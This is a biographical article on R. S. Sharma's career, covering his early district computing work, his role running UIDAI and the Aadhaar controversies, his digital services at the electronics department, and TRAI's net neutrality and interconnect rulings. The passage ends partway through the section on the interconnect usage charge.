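# R. S. Sharma: a civil servant's career in Aadhaar, telecom regulation and digital health

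## Mathematics, programming and state government, 1955 to 2009

Ram Sewak Sharma (born 1 October 1955) is a retired Indian civil servant who spent much of his career moving government records and services onto computers. From 2009 to 2013 he was the first Director General of the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which issues the 12-digit Aadhaar identity number. He later chaired India's telecom regulator and ran its National Health Authority. In retirement he is a distinguished visiting professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur. According to the consultancy BowerGroupAsia, he also chairs a task force on shared digital systems for the energy sector and leads a technology committee at the securities regulator.

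Most of Sharma's senior posts involved what governments now call digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems for identity, payments or data exchange on which public agencies and private firms build their own services. With a shared identity system, for example, a bank opening an account and a shop distributing subsidised grain can check who someone is without each keeping its own register. Sharma's projects before 2009 were separate applications, each for a single office or department, so they were not DPI in this sense. In these projects, as throughout his career, it is difficult to distinguish his own work from that of the department, its engineers and its contractors.

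### The service and the cadre

The Indian Administrative Service (IAS) is India's senior generalist civil service. Its officers run districts, state departments and federal ministries, and most enter through a national competitive examination. The federal government assigns each new officer to a state, known as the officer's cadre, and the assignment is normally permanent. A typical officer starts in a subdivision, then heads a district as District Magistrate (also called collector), overseeing land revenue, public order and much of the state's other local work. The officer later moves to departments in the state capital. The federal government also borrows officers from the states for fixed terms, which is called deputation, and they usually return to their states afterwards.

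Sharma joined the Bihar cadre in 1978 and moved to the Jharkhand cadre when Parliament created that state from southern Bihar in 2000. He worked in Bihar until the mid-1990s and in the federal Finance Ministry from 1995 to 2000, then studied in California for two years before working in Jharkhand from 2002. Some of his postings were short. He spent sixteen months in the district where he first wrote software, and an officer who moves that often seldom stays long enough to see whether a system lasts.

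### Education

Sharma comes from a village in the Agra district of Uttar Pradesh and had his early schooling in Firozabad, as Souvik Goswami wrote in a 2014 profile for the magazine eGov. The village had no primary school until recently, according to *Mr. Ram Sewak Sharma*, an IIT Kanpur alumni profile. He took a science degree at the University of Allahabad and in 1974 went to IIT Kanpur for a master's in mathematics. Some biographies say he finished in 1978, but the institute, which is the better authority on its own degrees, lists him under 1977.

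He began his formal training in computing more than twenty years later, in 2000, when he took leave as a senior officer to study computer science at the University of California, Riverside. He completed a second master's there in 2002. "I struggled, failed but did not give up," he told FactorDaily, an Indian technology site.

He added a doctorate from IIT Delhi in February 2018, while he was telecom regulator. His thesis, *Identity Schemes for Citizens* (Sharma, 2018), studies Aadhaar, the project he had run. A panel that included former UIDAI colleagues rated how far each design choice had served goals such as uniqueness, inclusion, speed and low cost. The thesis also covers "seeding", which means adding people's Aadhaar numbers to welfare departments' existing lists, where the same name may be spelled several ways. Sharma broke names into parts, built a dictionary of the parts, and compared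 methods that match them by sound or by spelling. He tested these on scholarship and pension records from Bokaro, a district of Jharkhand, counting correct matches, false matches and misses. The panel's ratings are the views of participants, so they are harder for an outsider to check than the matching method, which anyone with two lists of names can try.

### The firearms register in Begusarai

Sharma's first use of a computer was also to match one set of records against another. In his 2020 book, *The Making of Aadhaar*, he recalls arriving in January 1985 as District Magistrate of Begusarai, a Bihar district with a high crime rate. The police superintendent there, Arvind Verma, was a friend and classmate from IIT Kanpur. Sharma bought a DCM-Tandy computer with 64 kilobytes of memory and floppy disks instead of a hard drive. He writes that no officer in the government had bought a computer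 before him, a claim supported only by his own account. He used the manual to teach himself dBase, a database program with its own programming language.

He and Verma chose to work on the problem of lost and stolen guns. When a gun went missing, the police radioed its type, make and serial number to every district, and they radioed the same details when they recovered one. Clerks copied the messages into a register, but usually nothing more happened, because the serial numbers were long strings of letters and digits that nobody could compare by eye. A register of 1,000 entries would contain almost half a million possible pairs.

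Sharma and Verma had the register typed into dBase and indexed it by firearm type and serial number together. This sorted the records so that two entries for the same gun, one from the theft and one from the recovery, would appear next to each other, and a person reading down the list could spot them. The list contained 22 matching pairs. Some real matches may well have been missed, because a wrong character near the start of a serial number, from the radio operator or the typist, would have separated the two entries.

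In a better-known version of the story, usually cited to an Economic Times article of July 2010, the program solved 22 cases in 30 days. Sharma gives the same number in his book but no time period. By "solved" he means that each match identified an owner who could have the gun back, and that it could connect two crimes involving the same weapon, which gave investigators a lead. He mentions no arrests or convictions. The usual date of 1986, which FactorDaily also gives, is possible but not certain, since he left Begusarai in May of that year and the register was his first application.

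The same district later put its court records on a computer. The courts kept a register of hearings by date, with the names of the accused and the witnesses due to appear, but each police station needed a list of the people it had to bring in. The computer could print these lists from the register, and Sharma writes that each station's officer then had to report to the superintendent on whether those people had appeared. In the 1985 state election the district requisitioned private trucks, buses and jeeps, whose owners ordinarily waited months or years for payment while clerks worked out the amounts. The Indian Oil refinery at Barauni calculated the payments on its own computers from details the district supplied, and most owners got their money almost at once.

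Transferring teachers went less smoothly. Of the thousands who worked in the district's primary and middle schools, some had been in the same place for a decade and, by Sharma's account, were busier with politics than with lessons. He put the available information into a database, coded the transfer rules and had the computer generate the orders. The program applied the rules to every name in the database, so it transferred some teachers who had died. The newspapers reported this with amusement, and Sharma concedes that the records were not clean enough.

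He and Verma described the work in a booklet, *Computers in District Administration*. When they presented it, fellow officers usually asked under which rules they had bought the computer.

### Treasuries in Bihar, infrastructure finance in Delhi

Sharma's next district was Purnea, also in Bihar. Much less is recorded about the rest of his time in the state. IIT Kanpur credits him with computerised treasuries, grievance systems and land-record reforms as a District Magistrate in the 1980s, and with over-the-counter tax payment among the changes he made as Transport Commissioner and Director of Treasuries. Sandeep Sinha, reviewing Sharma's book in The Tribune, mentions records of land holdings and arms licences. These accounts don't include project dates, the number of offices involved or any measure of the effect.

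A treasury in this sense is the local office that pays the government's bills and takes in its receipts. Dataquest, an Indian technology magazine, reported in 2008 that the neighbouring state of Uttar Pradesh used to overrun its credit limit at the central bank because nobody could see its cash position in time. By 1996 the state had computers working in 20 treasuries, and officials could check the position every evening before deciding what to pay. The magazine credited an engineer at the National Informatics Centre, the federal government's in-house technology agency. It also named another of the agency's engineers, N. K. Prasad, among the people behind Bihar's statewide computerisation of land records. Sharma may have been early in his own districts, but a good number of others were doing this kind of work, and the agency's engineers extended some of it across whole states.

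From 1995 to 2000 he was on deputation to the Department of Economic Affairs in the federal Finance Ministry, first as a director and then as a joint secretary. He dealt with lenders such as the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank and was in charge of financing for highways, ports, airports and telecom, according to TRAI's *Information note to the Press* (2015), which the telecom regulator issued when he became its chairman. IIT Kanpur adds railways and describes the work as developing financing policy. Neither source mentions any software from these years, but the job gave him experience of large projects and of telecom, which he would later regulate.

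### The Jharkhand IT department

After returning from California in 2002, Sharma spent seven years in Jharkhand's government, heading departments that included rural development, education, and science and technology. The post most relevant to his later career was secretary of the information technology department, which Goswami dates to 2003–2006. TRAI says he was responsible for the state's IT policy and oversaw electronic projects in all its departments.

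The largest piece of infrastructure was the State Wide Area Network, one of the government data networks that states across India were setting up to link their capitals with district and local offices. Goswami calls Jharkhand the first state to start one, but the June 2006 interview he quotes supports a narrower claim. In it Sharma, who was himself the official in charge, said that Jharkhand was the first state to have appointed both an operator and a consultant, that its network had begun running that February, and that it was well ahead of many others.

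Two other projects reached the public more directly. The Jharkhand Automated Registration System computerised the registration of documents such as property deeds. The Pragya Kendras were the state's common service centres, local kiosks where people can apply for certificates and use other government services without travelling to an office. Dataquest listed both, along with the network, Jharnet, among the achievements of Sunil Kumar Barnwal, the state's IT director from March 2006 to January 2008. A director runs a department's projects day to day, under the secretary. Sharma was still IT secretary in June 2006, so the two men overlapped for at least a few months. Sharma probably set the policy and got the network going, and Barnwal probably did much of the delivery, but the split for any single project is not on record.

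Dataquest gives no figures for the kiosks opened, offices connected or deeds registered in Jharkhand, though it reports that a comparable registration system in Bihar, SCORE, covered all 111 registry offices. The Computer Society of India gave Jharkhand one state award in 2006, in a category for "future potential", and another in 2007. Manthan Award's *Special Appreciation Award for an Emerging State-2008* records a South Asian digital prize for the state's digital mapping, educational radio in schools and prison information system. The prize's grand jury met in Jharkhand that year, and the citation counted this in the state's favour. The awards are evidence that people in the field had noticed Jharkhand, but they do not show whether registering a deed there had become quicker or cheaper.

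Sharma's last posts in Jharkhand before he joined UIDAI were in science and technology and in drinking water and sanitation, according to ID World, a trade magazine that interviewed him in 2012.

### The Prime Minister's Award

IIT Kanpur lists the Prime Minister's Award for Excellence in Public Administration for 2008 among Sharma's honours but does not name the work that earned it. The government has given this award since 2006 to individual civil servants, groups and organisations. The published lists of winners do not support the entry. A government press release, *Awards for Public Administration* (2009), names all nine winning initiatives for 2007–08, and none is from Jharkhand. The closest to Sharma's field is Bihar's SCORE. According to Dataquest, Prasad worked on it from 2005, when Sharma was in Jharkhand. Governance Now's *Civil Service Day to honour efforts by individuals and groups*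 (2010) lists the nine winners for 2008–09, which also include no Jharkhand project.

The date could also come from a ceremony in April 2008, when the prime minister, Manmohan Singh, honoured a group of winners that included a team of officials who had organised relief after the 2005 Kashmir earthquake (The Hindu, *Vyas team gets award for saving lives during quake*, 2008). Sharma could have been among the other winners. But Indian Masterminds' *How Gumla Brought Jharkhand’s First PM’s Awards for Excellence* reports that no officer of the Jharkhand cadre had won until the head of Gumla district did, more than twenty years after the state's creation. Goswami, who is generous to Sharma throughout, wrote in 2014 only that he was "nominated". Later biographies may have turned a nomination into a win, which would fit all of this evidence. No source connects the award to a particular project.

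## Building Aadhaar and defending it, 2009 to 2026

In 2009 Sharma left Jharkhand to run UIDAI, which had almost no staff and no statutory basis. The federal government had created it that January as an office of the Planning Commission, the body that then drew up India's five-year plans. The agency was to give every resident exactly one number. Sharma traced the project to two earlier schemes in *R S Sharma*, an eGov interview from the agency's first months. The Home Ministry wanted an identity card for every citizen, and the IT ministry wanted numbers for people who received welfare. A group of ministers had tried since 2006 to reconcile the two.

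### Who did what at UIDAI

The government made Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, chairman with the rank of a cabinet minister. Nilekani recalled in an interview with Sachdeva (2010), *I just want to be a change agent*, that Sharma joined within a week of him. Sharma headed the administration as Director General and Mission Director until March 2013. According to *Selling the dream* (2020), The Week's review of Sharma's book *The Making of Aadhaar*, the two men at first shared a room and went from department to department like "salespersons". Nilekani also toured the states to win over their governments, while Sharma got the project past obstacles within the federal government. A technology group in Bangalore built the system, with the engineer Pramod Varma as chief architect.

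Sharma and Nilekani have each credited the other. In Business Standard's *How Aadhaar got its identity*, Sharma says talent came "squarely because of Nandan". Nilekani told Sachdeva that the agency moved quickly because Sharma, a civil servant of some 30 years, and his officers knew how to meet the government's requirements. Outsiders also shaped the design. The head of the National Informatics Centre chaired the committee on biometrics, and N. Vittal, a former anti-corruption commissioner, chaired the one on personal details. Most of what is known about who decided what comes from the participants, but their accounts agree that Nilekani provided the vision and political access, Sharma handled the administration, and the engineers designed the architecture.

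Staff lower in the organisation got along less well. Sharma describes a clash between recruits from private companies and career officials, and writes that the "fissures" disturbed him. He adds that he and Nilekani never took sides.

### The fight with the Home Ministry

The Home Ministry carried on with its own scheme, the National Population Register. The Registrar General, who ran the census, was compiling it, and both agencies were now collecting biometrics from the same people. He told Outlook that he had no quarrel with Aadhaar's standards but objected to the outside bodies that gathered its data. Outlook's *Aadhar, A Few Basic Issues* reported that the home minister, P. Chidambaram, had said the data did not meet security criteria and had asked the cabinet to look at the project again.

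*BOOK REVIEW*, a glowing notice on the publisher's website by Srinivas, a fellow IAS officer, also lists the Finance Ministry, the Planning Commission, Parliament and the government's National Advisory Council as opponents. By this account, the Finance Ministry gave its approval only after UIDAI had enrolled 100 million people.

The cabinet settled the dispute with the Home Ministry by having UIDAI enrol people in 18 states and the population register cover the rest, Sharma explained to Singh (2012) in *Aadhaar to help poor save more*. The register would also cover anyone UIDAI had missed in its 18 states, because registering with it was compulsory. The ministry still told parliament in August 2012 that it had found shortcomings in UIDAI's enrolment process, according to Lok Sabha's *Enrolment for Unique Identity Cards* (2012).

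The change of government in 2014 nearly led to Aadhaar's merger with the register. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had promised in its manifesto to review Aadhaar, and Sharma, by then federal electronics secretary, considered its victory the gravest threat the project had faced. Nilekani met the new prime minister, Narendra Modi, to argue for keeping it. Two days later the Home Ministry was still preparing the merger, according to Swarajya's *Modi, Nilekani And Aadhaar*. Sharma also argued for Aadhaar at a review meeting, explaining why the attendance system Modi wanted for officials needed it. The project survived, though it is hard to say which conversation mattered more.

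All this time UIDAI had no statute, and Sharma concedes in his book that this became a serious handicap. Khera (2019), an economist and one of the project's most persistent critics, argues in *Aadhaar* that it was the people enrolled who suffered, since no law set out why the state was collecting their data or what they could do if someone misused it. UIDAI had enrolled more than 800 million people by 2015, but Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016.

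### From enrolment to a number

UIDAI signed up "registrars", mainly state governments, public banks and insurers, to do most of the enrolling, and these could hire private agencies to run the enrolment centres. Every centre had to use UIDAI's software, so a person enrolling at a bank in Mumbai went through the same steps as one enrolling through a jobs programme in Orissa. The agencies earned money only for enrolments that produced a valid number. This rewarded speed and did not keep out fraud. Khera cites a government statement to parliament that 49,000 enrolment agencies had been blacklisted for malpractice.

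At the centre, an operator types in a person's name, age, gender and address. Sharma recalled in a talk at Governance Now that UIDAI had turned down a strong suggestion to add place of birth (Sharma, 2017, *The UID pioneer thinks Aadhaar controversies miss the point*). Khera's list is longer and includes the name of a parent or husband. The operator then takes a photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises. The iris scans were expensive and disputed, but Sharma defended them by arguing that fingerprints alone were only about 95% accurate.

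The central database then compares the applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled. This step, called de-duplication, makes the number unique. If the system finds no match, UIDAI issues a random 12-digit number. The digits contain no information about the holder, and nobody can work out a relative's number from them. UIDAI chose to issue a number rather than a smart card, which kept the cost down.

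De-duplication can go wrong in two ways: it can flag a genuine newcomer as a duplicate, or let a real duplicate through. UIDAI measured both in January 2012, when the database held 84 million people, and UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* put the first error at 0.057%. At a million enrolments a day, that is

1,000,000 × 0.00057 = 570

people a day whom the system wrongly flags and a human has to clear, the figure that Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* also gave. The newspaper took the rate to mean that 99.94% of the flagged cases were real duplicates, which doesn't follow. Suppose that 1,000 of the day's million applicants already have a number. The system misses 0.035% of real duplicates, according to The Hindu's *Spawning identities in packets*, so it would catch nearly all 1,000. The reviewers would then have about 1,570 cases on their desks, and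 more than a third of those would be innocent people.

Another 0.14% of applicants, or 1,400 a day, had biometrics too poor for the system to use, often because of manual labour. UIDAI's policy was to enrol them anyway after checking their personal details by hand.

These are UIDAI's own figures, published while the Home Ministry was questioning its data, as PTI's *UIDAI dismisses doubts over accuracy of unique ID system* (2012) noted. They also describe a database that was small by today's standards. If the risk of error per comparison stays the same, a database of 1.2 billion people produces about 14 times as many false flags, or some 8,000 a day. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, estimated that the chance of a mistaken match would rise about tenfold between the early and final stages of enrolment. Conference slides on Aadhaar hosted by NIST, the American standards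 institute, however, put the gain from using both fingers and irises at 10 to 100 times and conclude that error rates can stay low as the database grows.

### Authentication and e-KYC

Authentication is a much smaller job, because the system compares the person with a single record. A villager collecting a pension gives an Aadhaar number and presses a finger on a scanner, and UIDAI answers yes or no within seconds. According to other slides hosted by NIST, wrong refusals can be kept under 2.5% with a person's best finger and under 1% with the best two. These figures cover 98.2% of people. At a ration shop serving 400 customers a month, a 2.5% rate would mean ten were wrongly refused at the first attempt, not counting those outside the 98.2%.

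Sharma also wanted the number to work as a payment address. A department sends a list of Aadhaar numbers and amounts to the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's retail payment systems. The corporation looks up the bank linked to each number and routes the payment there. Someone who changes banks updates one entry instead of visiting every department.

In 2010 Nilekani said the database would only confirm identities and would share no data. But electronic "know your customer", or e-KYC, lets UIDAI, with the holder's consent, send a bank or phone company their verified name, address and other details, so neither side has to handle photocopies. Later services such as the document store DigiLocker and India's digital health IDs also use Aadhaar.

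### Cost and savings

In his 2017 talk, Sharma said that Aadhaar had cost less than Rs 10,000 crore (100 billion rupees) and had saved more than Rs 20,000 crore on cooking gas alone. His cost figure is plausible, since UIDAI had spent about Rs 11,400 crore by August 2019, but it leaves out what departments, shops and beneficiaries spent on using the system.

The claim about gas is much weaker. Under the reformed scheme, households paid the market price for a cylinder and received the subsidy in their bank accounts, which made it harder to draw the subsidy under several names. A 2016 audit by India's Comptroller and Auditor General found that subsidy payments in April to December 2015 were about Rs 23,300 crore lower than in the same months of 2014. About Rs 21,550 crore of the fall came from a lower subsidy on each cylinder, after world oil prices had collapsed. About Rs 1,760 crore, less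 than 8% of the total, came from households buying fewer subsidised cylinders. Not all of that smaller sum can be credited to Aadhaar, because the scheme also paid people who had no Aadhaar number, and the government was urging better-off families to give up the subsidy. Sharma's total may cover a longer period, but a figure of that size almost certainly includes savings from the fall in oil prices.

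The project had started with little evidence on this point. The Wire's *How Nandan Nilekani and technocrats saw the unique identity programme* describes an early presentation in which Nilekani put the annual loss from welfare programmes at a few billion dollars and could not recall any official study. Srinivas's review gives a later estimate of Rs 90,000 crore a year in benefits but doesn't show how it was calculated.

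### Who lost their rations

The best test of Aadhaar in welfare comes from Jharkhand, where Sharma had run the state's IT department. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the state government as it introduced fingerprint checks in shops that sell subsidised grain. They randomly chose 87 of 132 subdistricts to start the checks first, while the other 45 waited. The grain programme served about 15 million people in these subdistricts. Because the order was random, later differences between the two groups can be attributed to the checks.

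The checks by themselves did not reduce how much grain went missing. They raised the average household's cost of collecting its ration by about 17%. The value of the grain received fell by about 10% for the roughly one in four households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand. Although a fingerprint check can stop a person from collecting under someone else's name, a shopkeeper can still give a genuine customer less than the full ration. Khera had long argued that false identities were a small part of the problem.

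In 2017 the state began using the records of these transactions to work out how much grain each shopkeeper should still have, and cut new deliveries to match. Losses then fell sharply, but the economists estimate that between about a fifth and a third of the cut in deliveries came out of what families received. This is weaker evidence than the lottery provides, because it compares the months before and after the change. It suggests that using Aadhaar data this way can reduce theft but also leave innocent families with less grain.

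Khera met some of them during her fieldwork. One was a man in Chhattisgarh, bedridden since an accident in 2009, whose rations had stopped because he could not travel to enrol. Another was a mother of twins in East Godavari, a district that Sharma had named as one of UIDAI's pilots. She could not draw rations under the new system, and nobody could tell her why. Khera also attributes more than twenty deaths in Jharkhand to Aadhaar failures that cut off people's food. Reports of individual deaths can't establish how common such failures are, and the experiment did not measure deaths.

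In *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency*, Mudliar (2026) drew on a decade of research in rural Rajasthan to describe the burdens on people who do get their grain. When the shop's machine has no connection, they wait or come back another day. After three failed attempts with a worn fingerprint, a person may have to wait hours before trying again. The alternative is a code sent to the family's registered phone, but someone has to keep the phone in credit, and the main earner often has it at work. Many households send a child, whose fingerprints scan more easily, and the child misses school. Mudliar obtained official data showing that children from families below the poverty line were over-represented among those authenticating. She does not estimate the total burden, and official estimates of savings leave it out.

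Sharma has answered the charge of exclusion more than once. In 2012 he said that a state could enrol a pensioner on the spot and pay against the enrolment slip. At a book launch after the 2018 court judgment, Founding Fuel reported, he argued that exclusion came from the uses of Aadhaar and not from Aadhaar itself, and that whether to make it mandatory was a question of public policy. Departments did write the rules that turned people away, but by Sharma's own account UIDAI had a team of 30 to 35 people promoting Aadhaar to departments and helping them build it into their programmes.

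### Privacy and the published number

Sharma argues that Aadhaar's design protects privacy. UIDAI collects little data, encrypts what it holds and does not know why anyone has linked a number. A bank knows its customer's Aadhaar number, for example, but UIDAI does not know the customer's bank account. He also points out that Nilekani asked the prime minister for a privacy law in May 2010. Khera replies that the danger lies in the other databases. Once banks, airlines, hospitals and phone companies all store the same number, anyone who can access two of their databases can link the records, and the government can access many. Both descriptions are accurate, but the design Sharma defends does little to reduce the risk Khera describes.

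They also differ over what counts as a leak. Sharma said in 2017 that nobody had complained of an enrolment record getting out. By then government websites had published the Aadhaar numbers of people in the rural jobs programme. He did not consider this a leak, because the number is not secret and transparency law requires the government to publish lists of beneficiaries. When the Centre for Internet and Society reported that the government had exposed millions of numbers, the government sent the centre legal notices, according to Firstpost's *Dissent on Aadhaar new book highlights limitations of ID project*.

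The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right. In September 2018 it upheld the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one and let the government require the number for welfare benefits and income tax. It barred compulsory Aadhaar for bank accounts, phone connections and school admissions, and struck down the provision that private companies had relied on to demand the number. The dissenting judge held that the government had improperly passed the act as a money bill, which the upper house cannot block.

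Two months earlier, on 28 July 2018, Sharma had posted his Aadhaar number on Twitter and challenged anyone to show that they could harm him with it. He was then chairman of the telecom regulator, which had just recommended that users should own their personal data. Within hours people had posted his contact details, identity numbers and other personal information, and some had sent small sums to his bank account. UIDAI replied that none of this information came from its database and that most of it was already public. It then warned people not to post their own Aadhaar numbers.

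Sharma maintained that he had come to no harm. In his book he says he changed his passwords to stronger ones after the attempts began. In 2020 it emerged that the federal income-support scheme for farmers listed him as a beneficiary, though he had not applied. His challenge supported the narrow claim that knowing an Aadhaar number does not give access to UIDAI's records, but it was a poor test of the wider risk, because a senior official can expect help that a villager with a false entry against his name would not get.

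Sharma remains confident in Aadhaar. In The Core's *Dr. R S Sharma*, an interview from around 2025, he complained that the court's judgment had confined Aadhaar largely to government, banking and telecom, and called for many more private uses. He gave the example of a lender who accepts gold as security and needs to know that the borrower is not an impostor with stolen jewellery. He also said that Aadhaar and its successors were built on open source software and open interfaces.

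In *Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India*, Trikanad, Katira and colleagues (2026) assessed six Indian systems, mainly from government documents, and reached a different view. They found that Aadhaar e-KYC is publicly owned, but its core software is closed and only approved organisations can use its interfaces. UIDAI expanded it without public consultation. They call it "essentially mandatory" because people need it for welfare, phones and finance. More private uses would probably add to the pressure to use it, even if each were officially voluntary.

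### Scale, and the voter-ID dispute

UIDAI had issued about 1.38 billion Aadhaar numbers by October 2024. The system now handles about 100 million authentications a day, and UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million, its chairman said in IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). The original design allowed for a million an hour, or 24 million a day.

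Near-universal coverage has brought a new objection to Aadhaar. On 30 October 2026 Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister for panchayati raj (village-level government), said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for identifying beneficiaries, who would instead give their biometrics and voter card number (Choubey 2026, *Voter ID cards, not Aadhaar, to access Panchayati Raj benefits now*). His reason was that enrolment centres were now everywhere and could make a card for anyone in five minutes.

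The complaint has some merit. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) pointed out that several states have more Aadhaar numbers than people. In 2015 Delhi's total was 128% of its adult population. UIDAI blames old census figures and migration, but it has also been slow to cancel dead people's numbers. E. A. S. Sarma, a former Finance Ministry secretary, told the magazine that the minister's plan would violate the Aadhaar Act, whose stated purpose is to deliver benefits.

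Opposition politicians attacked the plan because the Election Commission's current voter roll revision has removed about 130 million names. Someone struck off the roll could lose a pension along with the vote. Jairam Ramesh of the Congress party said Aadhaar had already shut many people out of welfare and that the voter roll would exclude more (Nair, 2026, *Congress terms voter ID rule for welfare scheme benefits access ‘rights chori’*).

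On 6 November the minister partly retreated. He said in a video, reported in IANS's *Rahul Gandhi, Rajiv Ranjan Singh engage in war of words* (2026), that Aadhaar alone would not be the basis and that the government was adding biometric checks and the voter-card number. Ten days later Governance Now knew of no formal order. It is also unclear whom an order would affect, since the ministry does not itself run schemes that pay individuals. Voter rolls contain no fingerprints, so the biometric check would presumably still go through UIDAI.

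## Electronics secretary and telecom regulator, 2013 to 2020

Sharma returned to Jharkhand after UIDAI as chief secretary, the head of the state's civil service. Goswami reported that during Sharma's year there the state began using Aadhaar to distribute rations and record its employees' attendance. Sharma told the magazine that nearly 92% of residents had an Aadhaar number, and that officials advised anyone without one to enrol but did not turn them away. The state did not keep to this policy, and families without a linked number received less grain in the later fingerprint trial.

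In April 2014 the federal government chose Sharma as secretary of the Department of Electronics and Information Technology (DeitY), replacing J. Satyanarayana, who was retiring (Guptaa, 2014, *RS Sharma will be the new secretary at DeitY*). Sharma held the post for about fifteen months.

### Services that rely on Aadhaar

Government pensioners in India must prove once a year that they are alive. They used to do this by appearing at the bank or sending in a signed certificate. In November 2014 the government launched Jeevan Pramaan, which lets pensioners use an Aadhaar number and a fingerprint or iris scan instead, often at a local service centre. If UIDAI confirms the match, the system stores a digital life certificate for the pension office to collect. As at the ration shops, worn fingerprints are a problem, especially for old people.

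DigiLocker is a store for official documents. A school board or transport office keeps the original record and gives the holder a link to it. When the holder shares the link with an employer, the employer gets the document from the issuer, which makes forgery much harder. At first, people opened an account with their Aadhaar number and a code sent to their registered phone.

eSign lets a person sign a document online. The software computes a short digital fingerprint of the document, and the signer authenticates with Aadhaar. A licensed certifying company receives the signer's identity details from UIDAI, creates a signing key for this one use, signs the fingerprint and destroys the key. Any later change to the document would no longer match the signature. Before this, a signer usually had to buy a USB device holding a permanent key.

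Federal officials in Delhi also began to clock in by fingerprint, and a public website showed how many were at work. In 2015 the department told government offices to prefer open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, and to ask bidders who offered anything else to justify it. In a second policy, it told offices to publish their APIs, which let one program request data or a service from another. Both policies allowed exceptions.

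An IIT Kanpur profile credits Sharma with leading the creation of DigiLocker, eSign and Jeevan Pramaan. He was the official responsible for them, though government engineers and contractors wrote the software. The profile also lists e-KYC among the department's platforms, but UIDAI launched it before he arrived.

Its claim that his leadership "contributed significantly" to the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is harder to support. UPI lets people move money instantly between accounts at different banks, using a short address instead of an account number. The National Payments Corporation of India built it under the central bank's oversight. Nilekani advised, and volunteers at iSPIRT, a software industry group, helped. The central bank's governor launched UPI in April 2016, eight months after Sharma had left the department. Sharma's contribution was probably indirect. At UIDAI he had promoted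 using the Aadhaar number as a payment address, which UPI's designers included as an option, and e-KYC made it easier to open the bank accounts that UPI connects.

### What the regulator can order

Sharma became chairman of the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) on 10 August 2015, according to TRAI's biography of him, and served until the end of September 2020. He and the other members made TRAI's rulings in these years jointly.

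TRAI can set binding tariffs, terms for connecting networks and standards of service. It can only make recommendations on licences and radio spectrum, and the government's Department of Telecommunications makes the decisions. Companies can appeal against TRAI's tariff orders to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal. The Supreme Court has held that this tribunal cannot review TRAI's formal regulations, so companies challenge those in a high court.

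### Free Basics and the ban on discriminatory tariffs

Free Basics was a Facebook service that gave phone users free access to a limited set of websites. In India, Facebook offered it through Reliance Communications, a different company from Reliance Jio. Opponents said it violated net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not favour or block particular content or charge a different price for it. The dispute began before Sharma's appointment. The telecom department had set up a committee on net neutrality in January 2015, and TRAI had published its first consultation paper that March.

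On 9 December 2015 TRAI published a consultation paper asking whether phone companies should be allowed to charge different prices for data depending on the website or app. The paper did not mention Facebook's Free Basics, but Facebook urged its users to send TRAI ready-made messages supporting the service, and more than 1.4 million had arrived by the end of the month. "Consultation papers are not opinion polls," Sharma told The Hindu. He said the messages did not help TRAI draft a rule, but that it would write back to ask the senders for their views on the actual question. The opposing campaign, Save the Internet, also used a template, but its text answered TRAI's questions.

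The final count was about 2.4 million comments. Of these, 1.89 million supported Free Basics and 484,000 came from forums such as Save the Internet, according to TelecomTalk's *80% replies to TRAI consultation process on net neutrality follow Facebook templates*. Gadgets 360's *Trai Says Facebook's Actions Could Have Dangerous Ramifications for Policy Making* reported Facebook's claim that it had sent 11 million comments and that someone with access to TRAI's email account had blocked its messages. TRAI disputed the figure. In a letter of 18 January quoted by The Hindu, a TRAI official accused Facebook of trying to turn the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll".

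TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, issued on 8 February, bars phone companies from charging different prices for data according to its content. It also bars them from doing so indirectly, for example by refunding customers who use a certain app. Emergency services are exempt. So are closed networks that do not use the internet, unless a company uses one to evade the rule. Companies may give away data if customers can use it on the whole internet. Customers who had already bought a forbidden package could use it for up to six months.

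The penalty is Rs 50,000 a day, up to a maximum of Rs 5 million. That is very little for a national phone company, so the power to make a company withdraw the tariff matters more.

The phone companies argued that free access to a few sites would bring new people online, who would later pay for the rest, and that nobody had shown any harm. TRAI replied that most Indians were not yet online, so the companies would shape how those people saw the internet. It also asked how people who could not afford data now would afford it later, and argued that new websites without a deal would be at a disadvantage to large ones that had one. TRAI rejected the case-by-case approach of the United States and the European Union because long investigations would favour companies with money for lawyers. Its reasoning is careful but mostly argued from principle. The memorandum contains no estimate of how many people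 free access would have brought online, or how many would later have paid.

Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days. The case for it later weakened because full internet access became cheap anyway. Sharma said in ThePrint's *Does PM-WANI need a reset?* (2026) that a gigabyte had once cost Rs 274 and now costs about Rs 7. India had 137 million broadband subscribers in 2015 and more than a billion in 2025. The ban contributed little to these changes, since the main cause was the price war that followed Reliance Jio's launch in September 2016.

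The ban covered only prices, so an internet provider could still have slowed down a rival's video service or sold faster delivery to a favoured website. TRAI's *Recommendations On Net Neutrality* (2017) proposed that internet licences forbid blocking, slowing down and preferential speeds. Providers would still be able to manage congestion, protect their networks, obey court orders and offer "specialised services" that need guaranteed quality, provided these did not replace or degrade ordinary internet access. TRAI also left out content delivery networks, which store copies of popular material close to users. This could matter to smaller websites, because a large company can pay for such storage and get faster delivery without breaking the rule.

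TRAI issued these as recommendations because the government controls licences, and the government accepted most of them in 2018. For monitoring, TRAI had proposed an industry-led advisory body with members from universities and consumer groups. It was still issuing recommendations on monitoring in TRAI (2020), dated eight days before Sharma's term ended.

### The interconnect usage charge

When a customer of one phone company calls a customer of another, the caller's company pays the other for completing the call. In September 2017 TRAI cut this charge for calls between mobile phones from 14 paise (0.14 rupees) a minute to 6 paise, starting on 1 October. *The Telecommunication Interconnection Usage Charges (Thirteenth Amendment) Regulations, 2017* also set the charge to fall to zero in January 2020.

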